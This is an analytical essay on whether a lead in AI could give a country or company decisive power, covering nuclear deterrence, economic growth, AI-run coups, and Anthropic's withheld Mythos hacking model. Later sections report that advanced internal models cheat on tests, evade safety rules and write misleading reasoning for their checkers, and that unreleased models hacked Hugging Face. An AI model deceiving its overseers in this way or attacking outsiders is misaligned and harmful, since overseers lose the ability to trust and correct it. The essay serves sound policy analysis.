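A 90% chance of complete success would require about a 99.9% chance of destroying each launcher. In practice, failures would often share a cause, such as a type of decoy that the attacker's software didn't recognize. That would make complete success somewhat more likely than the formula implies, but a failed attack would leave many launchers intact. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so a missile defense that stopped 90% of them would still let 20 through.

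Nobody can test such an attack in advance, because a trial run against the real targets would look like the start of a war. Simulations are only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of secret systems. Lalwani doubts that a president would risk the country on an AI system's report that it had located every Chinese weapon. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its brief nuclear monopoly after 1945.

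How many nuclear weapons must survive an attack to deter it is partly a political judgment. Many academics think that losing even a few cities would be so terrible that a 90% successful strike is hardly better than none. US policy has long assumed that reducing the damage matters, since losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If that assumption is right, AI could give the side in the lead more bargaining power well before it made retaliation impossible.

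### Whether cheap engineering would change the balance

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, replies that these obstacles are mainly a matter of cost. An attacker would need to prevent a launch on warning, destroy submarines, mobile launchers and silos, intercept any surviving missiles, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leading country could then afford a dense network of radar satellites to detect submarine wakes, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which would reduce the expected deaths from tens of millions to tens of thousands and make leaders more willing to attack.

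The argument depends on what each side pays to counter the other. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the country building missiles wins the spending contest. If an interceptor cost $100,000 instead, the defending country would win.

But that is a hundredfold fall, and Pimpale forecasts a tenfold one, which would only make the two prices equal. Even a tenfold fall looks hard to achieve on Pimpale's own evidence. At two rocket companies, research and development made up 28–48% of spending and administration 21–22%. If AI did all of this work for free, total costs would fall by only a factor of two or three. The remaining 31–51% covers parts, materials, production engineering, and technicians who weld and assemble. For a tenfold reduction, AI would also have to cut these costs by two-thirds to four-fifths. That may be possible,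 because the price of many parts mostly reflects engineering and testing. For example, a satellite's star tracker can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand.

Pimpale also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same. If the leader's AI divides its costs by a and the rival's AI divides its own costs by b, then interceptors are cheaper than missiles only if:

10 ÷ a < 1 ÷ b, or a ÷ b > 10

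A leader that cut its engineering costs twentyfold would have only a twofold advantage over a rival that cut them tenfold. Any country can run open-weight models, which have been matching frontier models within about eight months. To gain a decisive advantage, a leader would therefore need AI good enough to make its engineering cost less than a tenth as much as the rival's, or it would need to use its lead before the rival could use similar AI.

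Better AI may also help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* recounts an argument by Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, that AI could improve military deception and act as a "fog of war machine". Geist thinks that combining all the sensor data needed for a successful first strike may be too hard for any computer. Winter-Levy is less sure.

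### When a temporary opening could be enough

All these countermeasures take time. According to Winter-Levy, the important comparison is between how quickly AI progress turns into a military advantage and how quickly the threatened country adapts. Suppose a leader needs D months to deploy a new capability, and its rival takes N months to notice the effort and another A months to counter it. If both clocks start together, the leader has an opening of:

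N + A − D months

A leader has an opening only if it can use an advance before its rival can notice and counter it. Suppose the leader needs 60 months to build a satellite network, and the rival notices after 12 and needs 24 more to respond. The countermeasures are then ready two years before the network. But if a software breakthrough can find launchers in data the leader already collects, the leader might be able to use it after 3 months. If the rival needs 12 months to notice it and 12 more to respond, the opening lasts 21 months. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why the most worrying advances are ones that need little new hardware and leave few visible signs.

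Such openings have occurred before, though none was large enough for a disarming strike. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea. A very fast intelligence explosion could create a larger opening. Winter-Levy still expects testing, military planning and leaders' caution to slow the attacker, but both interviewees say such an explosion could change their conclusions.

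A leader could gain a great deal without being able to prevent nuclear retaliation. AI-guided weapons could be decisive against a country without nuclear arms, and could help take disputed territory from a country that has them. Fearon expects these weapons to favor defenders in general, because attackers must cross open ground, where they are exposed. But Fearon makes an exception for a leader that could disable a rival's military networks while protecting its own, which could make conventional attacks much more effective for a while. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that one insect-sized lethal drone for every person on Earth would fit inside one large aircraft hangar. The owner of such a stockpile could kill vast numbers of people, but a nuclear-armed country could still retaliate.

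### Rivals who act before the lead is decisive

A rival that expects to be dominated has a reason to attack while it still can. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, proposes a stable arrangement based on this threat, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). If a country appeared close to superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project covertly, then launch open cyberattacks, and bomb its data centers as a last resort. Every country would know this, so none would try to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues consider sabotage cheaper and more reliable than trying to win the race.

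A large lead may provoke others to try to end it. The leader would then have to protect its data centers, power supply and staff while its AI is alarming but not yet strong enough to defend them. A company could not do this without a state's support.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the arrangement might buy time but doubt it would last. Bombing data centers doesn't stop researchers from finding better algorithms or engineers from designing better chips, and after enough progress a developer might not need a large data center at all. AI could also make projects much harder to hack, leaving rivals with only military strikes, which might hit the wrong building or start a nuclear war. The arrangement also requires all the governments involved to believe that superintelligence is either extremely dangerous or decisive, since otherwise they won't expect anyone to attack. Sabotage also has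 to come early. Pimpale points out that once the lead is large enough, the leader has already trained the AI that rivals wanted to prevent.

Fear of a decisive advantage can start a war even if no such advantage is possible. Patell and Guest include a simple model of this problem. A rival must decide whether to fight now, at a cost of c, or trust a leader that currently has no wish to dominate it. With probability p, the leader's intentions change once it has the power, and the rival then loses V. It refrains from attacking only if:

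p × V ≤ c

If domination would be five times as bad for a rival as a war now, the rival attacks once it thinks the probability of being dominated is above 20%. Promises made today do little to lower that probability, because leaders change and the temptation to dominate grows with the power to do so. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about real cases, in which rivals doubt that a decisive advantage is possible or that the side ahead will reach one, and may expect to catch up.

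*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry more resilient so that a strike would achieve less, which would reduce the incentive to attack. That would make war less likely, but it would also remove one of the main ways to stop a leader.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A leader might instead become so rich that nobody could compete with it. Small differences in growth compound over time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that if the US economy had grown by 1.5% a year from 1950 to 2020, about half its actual rate, it would have ended up roughly the size of Germany's.

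A head start alone doesn't produce a widening ratio when growth is steady. If two economies both double every ten years and one is five years ahead, the leader stays about 1.4 times as large. The ratio grows if the growth rate itself keeps rising. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a toy model in which an economy's size at time t is e raised to the power tⁿ, with n above 1. A leader that is c units of time ahead on the same path is then larger by a factor of:

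e^((t + c)ⁿ − tⁿ)

With n = 2 and a head start of c = 1, the leader is about 20 times as large as the follower at t = 1 and almost 150 times as large at t = 2. The result depends heavily on the head start. With c = 0.25, the leader is 1.8 times as large at t = 1 and 2.9 times at t = 2. The model leaves out everything that could help the follower catch up, such as trade, copying and investment from the richer economy.

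For a lead to become decisive, AI would have to do most of the work in the economy, including physical work. The leader would need robots, factories, mines and power plants that could build more of themselves at an increasing pace. A shortage of any essential input or a delay in getting permission to build would slow the whole process. People might also move their money and skills to the leader, or governments might tax it and restrict its trade.

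A single company would have to grow much more than a large country to match the output of the rest of the world. World output is more than $100 trillion a year. Anthropic's revenue of $65 billion would have to double between ten and eleven times to match it, and revenue overstates a company's own output because it includes the value of what the company buys from others. A country that produces a quarter of the world's output would only have to triple its output to equal everyone else combined, if theirs stayed the same.

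A leader could also use a brief advantage to take things that are hard to win back. It might buy rare earth minerals, materials for chips or the best sites for power plants before others saw how valuable they would become, and it would still own them if a rival's better model ended its software lead. It might also put solar farms on the high seas or in space, where the law is unclear, file huge numbers of patents, or shape regulations in its favor.

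These gains last only as long as others respect them or cannot challenge them. A government can cancel a patent or seize a mine on its own territory, so a company would need its government's protection. The leading model developers don't even own most of the data centers they use. States with armies are better able to keep what they take, especially in space or at sea.

To be decisive, a lead must also turn wealth into control over people who don't want to obey. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, as Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours, but cannot make it give up what it considers vital. If nuclear-armed countries can still retaliate, a country that outgrows everyone else could dominate trade and technology and outspend its rivals in every field, but it could not conquer rivals that have nuclear weapons. For countries without such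 weapons or a strong AI industry, the difference between such dominance and conquest might hardly matter. Segal warns in *The AI Balance of Power* that self-improving AI could leave even rich middle powers such as Japan and the European Union permanently behind.

### Replacing the people whose cooperation rulers need

Rulers depend on many other people. Soldiers can refuse to shoot at a crowd, officials can delay an illegal order or leak it, and a dictator's supporters can back someone else. Even a very rich or well-armed leader has to keep enough of these people on their side.

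*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how AI could remove this limit. A leader could replace the police, army and civil service with AI systems and robots that are completely loyal to the leader. Popular uprisings would then be much less likely to succeed, because protesters could no longer persuade the security forces to change sides. The regime could also outlast its founder, because it could keep a copy of a loyal model and use it indefinitely, whereas human supporters grow old and change their minds.

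Taking control of a state this way requires AI that can do the state's essential jobs reliably without people who could stop it. Using force also requires physical machines, such as drones, and the factories and fuel to keep them running. The AI must then be given legal authority, and it must obey a particular person or group even when their orders are illegal. Hidden instructions or a cyberattack could make it obey them, so a company that built the systems, or an enemy who broke into them, might be able to take control. The clearest cases are coups by heads of companies or heads of state.

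People can interrupt the replacement of soldiers and officials by AI at many points. Soldiers and officials would see their replacements arrive and could resist while they still had their jobs. A legislature could require human approval for the use of force, buy systems from several competing suppliers, or let independent experts check the systems for hidden loyalties. These protections need to be in place before AI can run the whole state, because a small force might be enough for a coup if it controlled the right buildings and networks.

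Replacing people would also weaken one argument that technical superiority doesn't bring political control. Winter-Levy points out that the United States had far better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but lost both wars. It needed local allies and officials, and the public at home grew tired of the casualties and the cost. A country with cheap robot soldiers and administrators would face less of that pressure. It could still fail to understand the place it was trying to rule, and the people there could still fight back.

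The leader might instead use AI to win power by persuading people. Fearon considers it fanciful that AI could quickly make large majorities believe whatever its owner wanted, and expects it to increase distrust and division. That could weaken a rival government, but it would not give the leader control over the rival's country.

### The argument that adoption is slow

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people who expect sudden dominance confuse capability with power, which they define as the ability to change the world. Before a new AI method can have that effect, it has to become a useful product, and organizations have to adopt it and reorganize their work around it. Electric motors did little for factory productivity for decades, until owners redesigned buildings and production lines to suit them. Narayanan and Kapoor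 expect AI to spread over decades too, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators or managers demand proof that a system is safe.

They also distinguish between how many people use AI and how much each person uses it. In one survey, 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but its use accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

If they are right, a leading developer cannot turn a few months' lead into control of the economy or the army, because rivals will have equally good models long before customers and governments finish adopting the first one. Fearon makes a similar argument about armies. A brilliant plan for a drone swarm still needs factories, trained units and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. The largest military benefit might go to whichever country is best at reorganizing its defense industry, which depends more on its institutions than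 on its AI.

Their argument is strongest for hospitals, courts and existing armies, and weaker for work that needs few people's permission. An AI company can use its own models for research as soon as it has trained them, and some businesses have adopted AI quickly, as Anthropic's sevenfold rise in revenue in the first seven months of 2026 shows. A determined government in a crisis could remove many of the usual delays. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a company could build an automated army from scratch instead of reforming an old one. The new army would avoid the old one's habits and paperwork, but the company would still need factories, materials and a way to hide what it was doing.

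### Why one step ahead may not be enough

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a decisive advantage may require a lead of many steps, and their argument applies to all three routes. If AI improves gradually, rivals close behind the leader will have AI that is almost as good. They can use it to find many of the same software flaws, hide their weapons better and cut their own costs.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum support this with the work of Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and doubt that AI will quickly produce military dominance. Military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow. Theft also keeps rivals close, because a rival that cannot train an equally good model may be able to steal one, though it must also have the chips and skill to use it. AI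 companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five can withstand the most determined attacks by well-resourced states.

The argument fails if the leader can advance many steps before its rivals advance one. This could happen in an intelligence explosion, when a delay of months would mean an enormous difference in capability. The argument also fails if a small improvement crosses an important threshold. If one model can find every mobile launcher and the model before it misses a tenth of them, the two may get similar benchmark scores but have very different military value. Finally, nearly equal AI is not much help to a rival that lacks the weapons, satellites, factories or data to use it.

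Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that an intelligence explosion might leave nobody with a decisive advantage. The faster AI improves, the less time its developer has to make sure it stays under control. A company that lost control of its AI would not possess the great power it had created.

### GPT-5 against these requirements

GPT-5 met none of the conditions for a decisive advantage. METR estimated that it could complete software tasks that take humans about 2 hours and 17 minutes with a 50% success rate, but only tasks that take roughly 25 minutes with an 80% success rate.

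The military route would involve far larger projects. A thousand engineers working for five years put in about ten million hours. People can divide such a project into two-hour tasks, but somebody has to define those tasks, notice which results are wrong and make the parts work together. If a plan needed ten two-hour steps in a row, and GPT-5 had an independent 50% chance of getting each one right, it would complete all ten without help about once in a thousand attempts. It would do better if engineers checked every step, but they would still limit the pace.

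The United States also lacked the hardware. It planned to launch the first satellite of its new radar constellation in 2028, according to Pimpale, and one satellite cannot monitor the world's oceans. Even with a perfect design from GPT-5, the United States would have had to launch the rest.

GPT-5 was equally far from what the economic route requires. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $13 billion in August 2025, roughly 0.013% of world output, and would have had to double almost thirteen times to equal world output. GPT-5 helped office workers and programmers, but it could not replace soldiers or officials, or run mines and factories on its own. OpenAI had also made it available to the public, so a government or a rival company could use the same model. Its lead of two or three months over the next-best model was far too small for any of the three routes.

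GPT-5 could be dangerous without giving OpenAI power over anyone. As a precaution, OpenAI put the reasoning version in its high-capability category for biology and chemistry, although it had no definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It did not put the model in that category for hacking or for improving AI, the two abilities that would matter most to a developer trying to turn a software lead into a larger advantage without building much hardware.

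## Powerful models that only their developer can use

OpenAI began giving GPT-5 to ChatGPT users on the day it announced the model. Free users had lower usage limits than paying users, and only Pro subscribers got the stronger GPT-5 Pro.

An unreleased model strengthens only its developer and the partners it chooses, whereas a model on sale also strengthens its buyers. Suppose a model can find weaknesses in a bank's software. If the developer sells the model, the bank can look for the weaknesses itself. If the developer keeps it, the model is no more capable, but the developer has power over the bank, which has to hope that the developer is honest and well protected against thieves.

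Cotra describes an extreme version in which one company's AI becomes vastly better than everyone else's. The police and the army might then need that company's AI to protect them from the same AI. The company could also refuse to sell it to anyone, including the government, and use it to design weapons that threaten the US military. Cotra considers this plausible if AI research accelerates very fast.

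### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

The best real case so far is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and did not release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a general-purpose model that can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In a few weeks, Anthropic used it to find thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. The model found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance.

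Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for hacking. According to the news site VKTR, the company said these abilities came from general improvements in reasoning and programming. Any rival that builds an equally good programming model can therefore expect it to be good at hacking too, even if the rival doesn't intend that.

Anthropic withheld the model because it had no safeguards that could reliably stop customers from using it for attacks. Instead, it set up Project Glasswing, which gave access to the model to organizations that would use it to repair important software. The eleven launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use.

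By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect over 100 million people.

### How far ahead Mythos was

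Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) checked Anthropic's description against the public evidence. To attack through a software flaw, a hacker has to find it and then write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out the same month and was available to everyone, was about three months ahead, so the gap between the two models was roughly four months of normal progress.

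The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Twenty-one organizations recorded serious flaws at 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on the search also rose steeply, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a heavily audited open-source project, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) also cites an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well when people gave it more help.

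The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the models on simulated company networks. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that an early version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 completed it in two. A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5, and was the first model to complete a second, harder network. Each model had only ten attempts, so chance could explain some of that difference.

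Anthropic had the best hacking model for a while, but within weeks anyone could buy a model close to it. Anthropic had exclusive access only to the gains in ability from the last few months of progress.

### How governments reacted

US officials wanted Mythos for the government and also wanted a say in who else got it. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that in April the White House was negotiating to use the model in federal agencies while the administration was trying to blacklist Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The White House then opposed Anthropic's proposal to give about 70 more companies access, citing security and a shortage of compute, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic told reporters that "compute is not a constraint" and went ahead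 with its larger expansion in June after weeks of work with the government.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of the model with safeguards against misuse, to the public. Three days later the US government ordered it to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. The company replied that the method had exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find.

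The government lifted the order after 18 days, Axios reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). It had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who had access |
|---|---|
| Before 7 April | Anthropic and partners who tried Mythos Preview early |
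| 7 April | Eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organizations |
| 2 June | About 150 more organizations, once they met Anthropic's security requirements |
| 9 June | The public, through Fable 5; selected customers, through Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | No customers for Fable 5 or Mythos 5 |
| Late June | Organizations approved by the US government, through Mythos 5 |
| 1 July | The public again, through Fable 5 |

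A company with an exclusive model evidently does not decide alone who may use it. The US government cut off access to the model for customers in every other country by sending a letter. For a foreign hospital or power company, it makes little difference whether Anthropic or the US government controls its access, since it has no say in what either decides.

### How long exclusive access to a hacking ability lasts

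A developer's exclusive access to a capability ends no later than when an open-weight model matches it. Open-weight models generally lag by about four months, but the lag is longer in hacking, where Barry put it at six to seven months in October 2026. The best open-weight model at that time was Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in July, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On short tasks that test one skill at a time, Z.ai's older GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model has to plan a long attack, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it has few such networks.

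These lags come from past models, so they could not show how long others would need to match a sudden jump like Mythos. At the end of the year, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's model performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new and better defended networks. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, about five months after Mythos 5 came out on 9 June and seven months after Anthropic announced the slightly weaker Mythos Preview.

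In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months. One company had such a model slightly sooner than that and gave it away.

A developer therefore seems to have a particular hacking ability to itself for weeks before its closest rival matches it, and for about half a year before everyone else does. By then the leader usually has something better, so it could always have some exclusive ability without keeping any one of them for long. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete AISI's hardest network, and Mythos 5 was no longer Anthropic's strongest model.

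The ability also becomes cheaper as it spreads. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for a web browser into working attacks before users received the update.

### The gap between released and unreleased models

Nobody outside the companies can measure how much better their unreleased models are, because those models rarely appear on public benchmarks. One way to estimate the gap is to measure how long a company has a model before the public does. Some Glasswing partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before 7 April, and Fable 5 reached the public nine weeks after that date, so the delay was about three months. Three months of progress amounts to 3.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the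 frontier's pace of 14 points a year, or about 7 points at the 29 points a year of Anthropic's internal trend.

This estimate is very rough because it rests on one model family, and delays vary. OpenAI was holding back GPT-6 Astra by mid-August 2026 and announced on 1 September that it would release the model soon, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). That implies a delay of at least a few weeks. Other models may never be released. In August Anthropic revealed that it had an internal "Model 2", stronger than Mythos 5, which it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff used it heavily for programming and generating data. Anthropic called it a "noticeable improvement", but a smaller one than the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

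Mathematics offers more dramatic signs. In November an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, open for more than 150 years. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). An unreleased OpenAI model had helped solve hundreds of other problems. Customers had achieved nothing comparable to the Riemann proof with the models on sale. But such a proof also depends on the expert who guides the model and how long the model runs, so it doesn't cleanly measure the model's capability.

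Parekh (2026), in *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It*, estimates how much more computing the companies' researchers use than customers do. One research run at Anthropic used 31 million tokens in about 36 hours, roughly ten times what a customer could get in that time from a $200-a-month subscription. At the public price of the best models, though, those tokens would cost only about $1,250, which many companies and universities could afford. They mainly lacked access to the model.

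A gap of several points is a reasonable guess, and it could have grown by the end of 2026. Each extra month a company holds a model back adds between 1 and 2.5 points to the gap, depending on which of the two rates is right.

The gap between the leading companies' internal models may be much smaller. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic, takes exponentially more computing time as it gets larger. OpenAI published a refutation by an unreleased model on 26 October 2026. Anthropic published its own refutation that month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and dated its internal model's discovery of the main algorithm to 16 October. Computer scientists had worked with the hypothesis for more than two decades, so two companies refuting it in the same month would be quite a coincidence if one were far ahead.

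This is only one problem, and OpenAI and Anthropic may have started work on it at different times or used very different amounts of compute. Neither has published enough to tell. The result is also no evidence of what Google or the Chinese developers have internally. But if OpenAI and Anthropic are as close as it suggests, neither has a decisive advantage over the other, even though both may be well ahead of everyone who has to buy a model from them.

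### Employees who oppose release

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest models can be safely released. The report draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who described unreleased models as "far more powerful" than the public ones. Some people in these debates want to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others want the companies to stop training new ones.

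Their concern is mainly about control. Training rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating on them, which can include going around safety rules. Researchers used to catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people who check it.

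Mills gives no figure for how many employees agree, and worried people are probably more likely to talk to a reporter. "Far more powerful" is also vague. Both companies had been courting investors for a stock market listing, so they have some interest in being known for impressive secret models, though stories about models that nobody can control seem unlikely to attract investors.

With Mythos, Anthropic mainly feared what customers would do with the model. The employees fear the model itself, and keeping it internal does much less to address that danger. An Anthropic spokesperson likewise told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Mills reports that unreleased models had already harmed outsiders by hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models for download.

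### Misuse against exclusive power

Withholding a dangerous model makes it harder for criminals and hostile states to misuse and also leaves the developer with an ability that nobody else has.

The main argument for withholding a model is that defenders are slow and need time before attackers can use it. If Mythos Preview had gone on general sale in April, attackers could have started on the same day as defenders. Partners had found 10,000 serious flaws by the beginning of June, and Kimi K3.1 Pro became freely available five months later. To repair all the flaws before then, they would have had to fix about 2,000 a month, and users would still have had to install the repairs. Anthropic considers the bottleneck to be checking and repairing flaws rather than finding them.

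Safeguards on a public model would have helped, but Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and thinks people will probably find some that unlock everything. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a similar view from Papadatos of SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk. Hospitals can't adapt within a week, as criminals can. A company that withholds a model can also decide to release it later, but it can't recall weights it has already published.

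*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes "Black October", a rush of critical flaws in widely used software that strained the people who respond to attacks. Lambert sees it as the point when AI's risks to computer security began to materialize.

However, the developer chooses whom to protect. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals will need the best defensive tools, but Glasswing had about 200 members after its expansion, at most one in a thousand of those. Many of the first partners were among the richest companies in the world, and three of them, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also own much of the computing power that AI developers depend on. Z.ai used this limited access to argue for its own model. Baptista and Chen report in Reuters that Z.ai thinks small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too,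 and that a few closed-model companies should not control them.

Hugging Face is a good example for this side because it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to help defend itself during the breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos considers that overstated, and one successful defense can't settle the matter. Still, a victim that needs help against a developer's secret model is in a bad position if only that developer can provide it.

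Exclusive access also gave Anthropic knowledge that could have been very valuable to an attacker. In April it knew of thousands of unrepaired flaws in software that governments, banks and armies use. It reported flaws to the software's maintainers, and for many of the flaws it published a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that will later prove what it knew that day. The fingerprints cannot prove that Anthropic knew of no other flaws, so outsiders had to trust it on that, and they would have to trust the next company in the same position, whoever runs it.

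Withholding Mythos was probably the better choice, because it gave defenders some time and GPT-5.5 kept Anthropic's exclusive advantage small. The balance of benefits and risks would be worse if a company used a model for its own research for a year and never sold it. Rivals could not distill the model, customers could not use it to protect themselves, and it could still escape its developer's control. The developer might also gain the most from it when AI was speeding up AI research.

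Companies have started to restrict particular abilities instead of whole models. OpenAI planned to sell GPT-6 Astra widely but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. Since October, Anthropic has let security professionals apply for three levels of access to its best models, and those who qualify face fewer blocks. Even Z.ai initially gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

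Releasing a restricted version gives the public most of a model's benefits, but harmful uses are hard to separate from harmless ones. A programmer who repairs a flaw needs many of the same skills as a hacker who exploits it, and many users complained that Fable 5's safeguards blocked harmless work. The developer also keeps the unrestricted version. If it misused that version, its victims would need help from a rival that had an equally strong model and was willing to share it.

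## One company or any company

Outsiders may have more or less to fear from a company with a powerful private model depending on who runs the company. Companies differ in their aims, rules and past behavior. But if a model is strong enough to be dangerous in anyone's hands, a better owner offers little protection. People inside AI companies have argued about this since before OpenAI released its first model.

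### OpenAI's founding

Google bought DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if somebody was going to develop advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman, Musk and several others founded OpenAI that December as a nonprofit.

Two years later the founders were discussing a for-profit company, and Musk wanted to control it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and leading researcher, objected in an email that Musk's lawsuit against Altman later made public. AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* quotes it. Sutskever wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and shared Musk's concern that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create one. He opposed "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose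 to" for the same reason.

OpenAI's founders first worried about Google. By 2017, Sutskever had the same worry about anyone in sole charge of such a project, including one of the founders.

People who distrusted whichever company was ahead have repeatedly founded new ones. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk founded xAI in 2023. A decisive advantage is harder to get when several companies are close in capability, but Cotra points out that a tighter race also leaves developers less room to make sure they can control their AI.

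### How much the companies differ

Formal control of the companies varies a lot. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta. A nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's business. Anthropic gave the power to choose most of its directors to a trust with no financial stake in the company.

OpenAI's board tested such a safeguard in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were gone. The board had the legal power to remove him but could not run the company without its staff. If AI did most of the staff's work, the outcome of a similar conflict might depend on whose orders the AI followed.

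The companies' rules also differ and can change. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons and dropped the promise in 2025. Anthropic kept its limits on military use in 2026, even when it lost government business as a result.

Outsiders also have trouble judging what a company's leaders want. In November 2026 Axios reported that executives at other companies objected to what they considered a common view inside Anthropic, that humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it absurd to attribute such a view to him and said legitimate democratic processes must govern AI. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Lovely (2026) thinks this dispute over motives misses the larger problem, which is that all these companies are racing to build machines that can replace people even though nobody voted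 for it.

### The Pentagon against Anthropic

The US Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In letters dated 3 March 2026, the department told Anthropic that it had designated the company a supply chain risk. The designation bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) reports that no American company had received one before.

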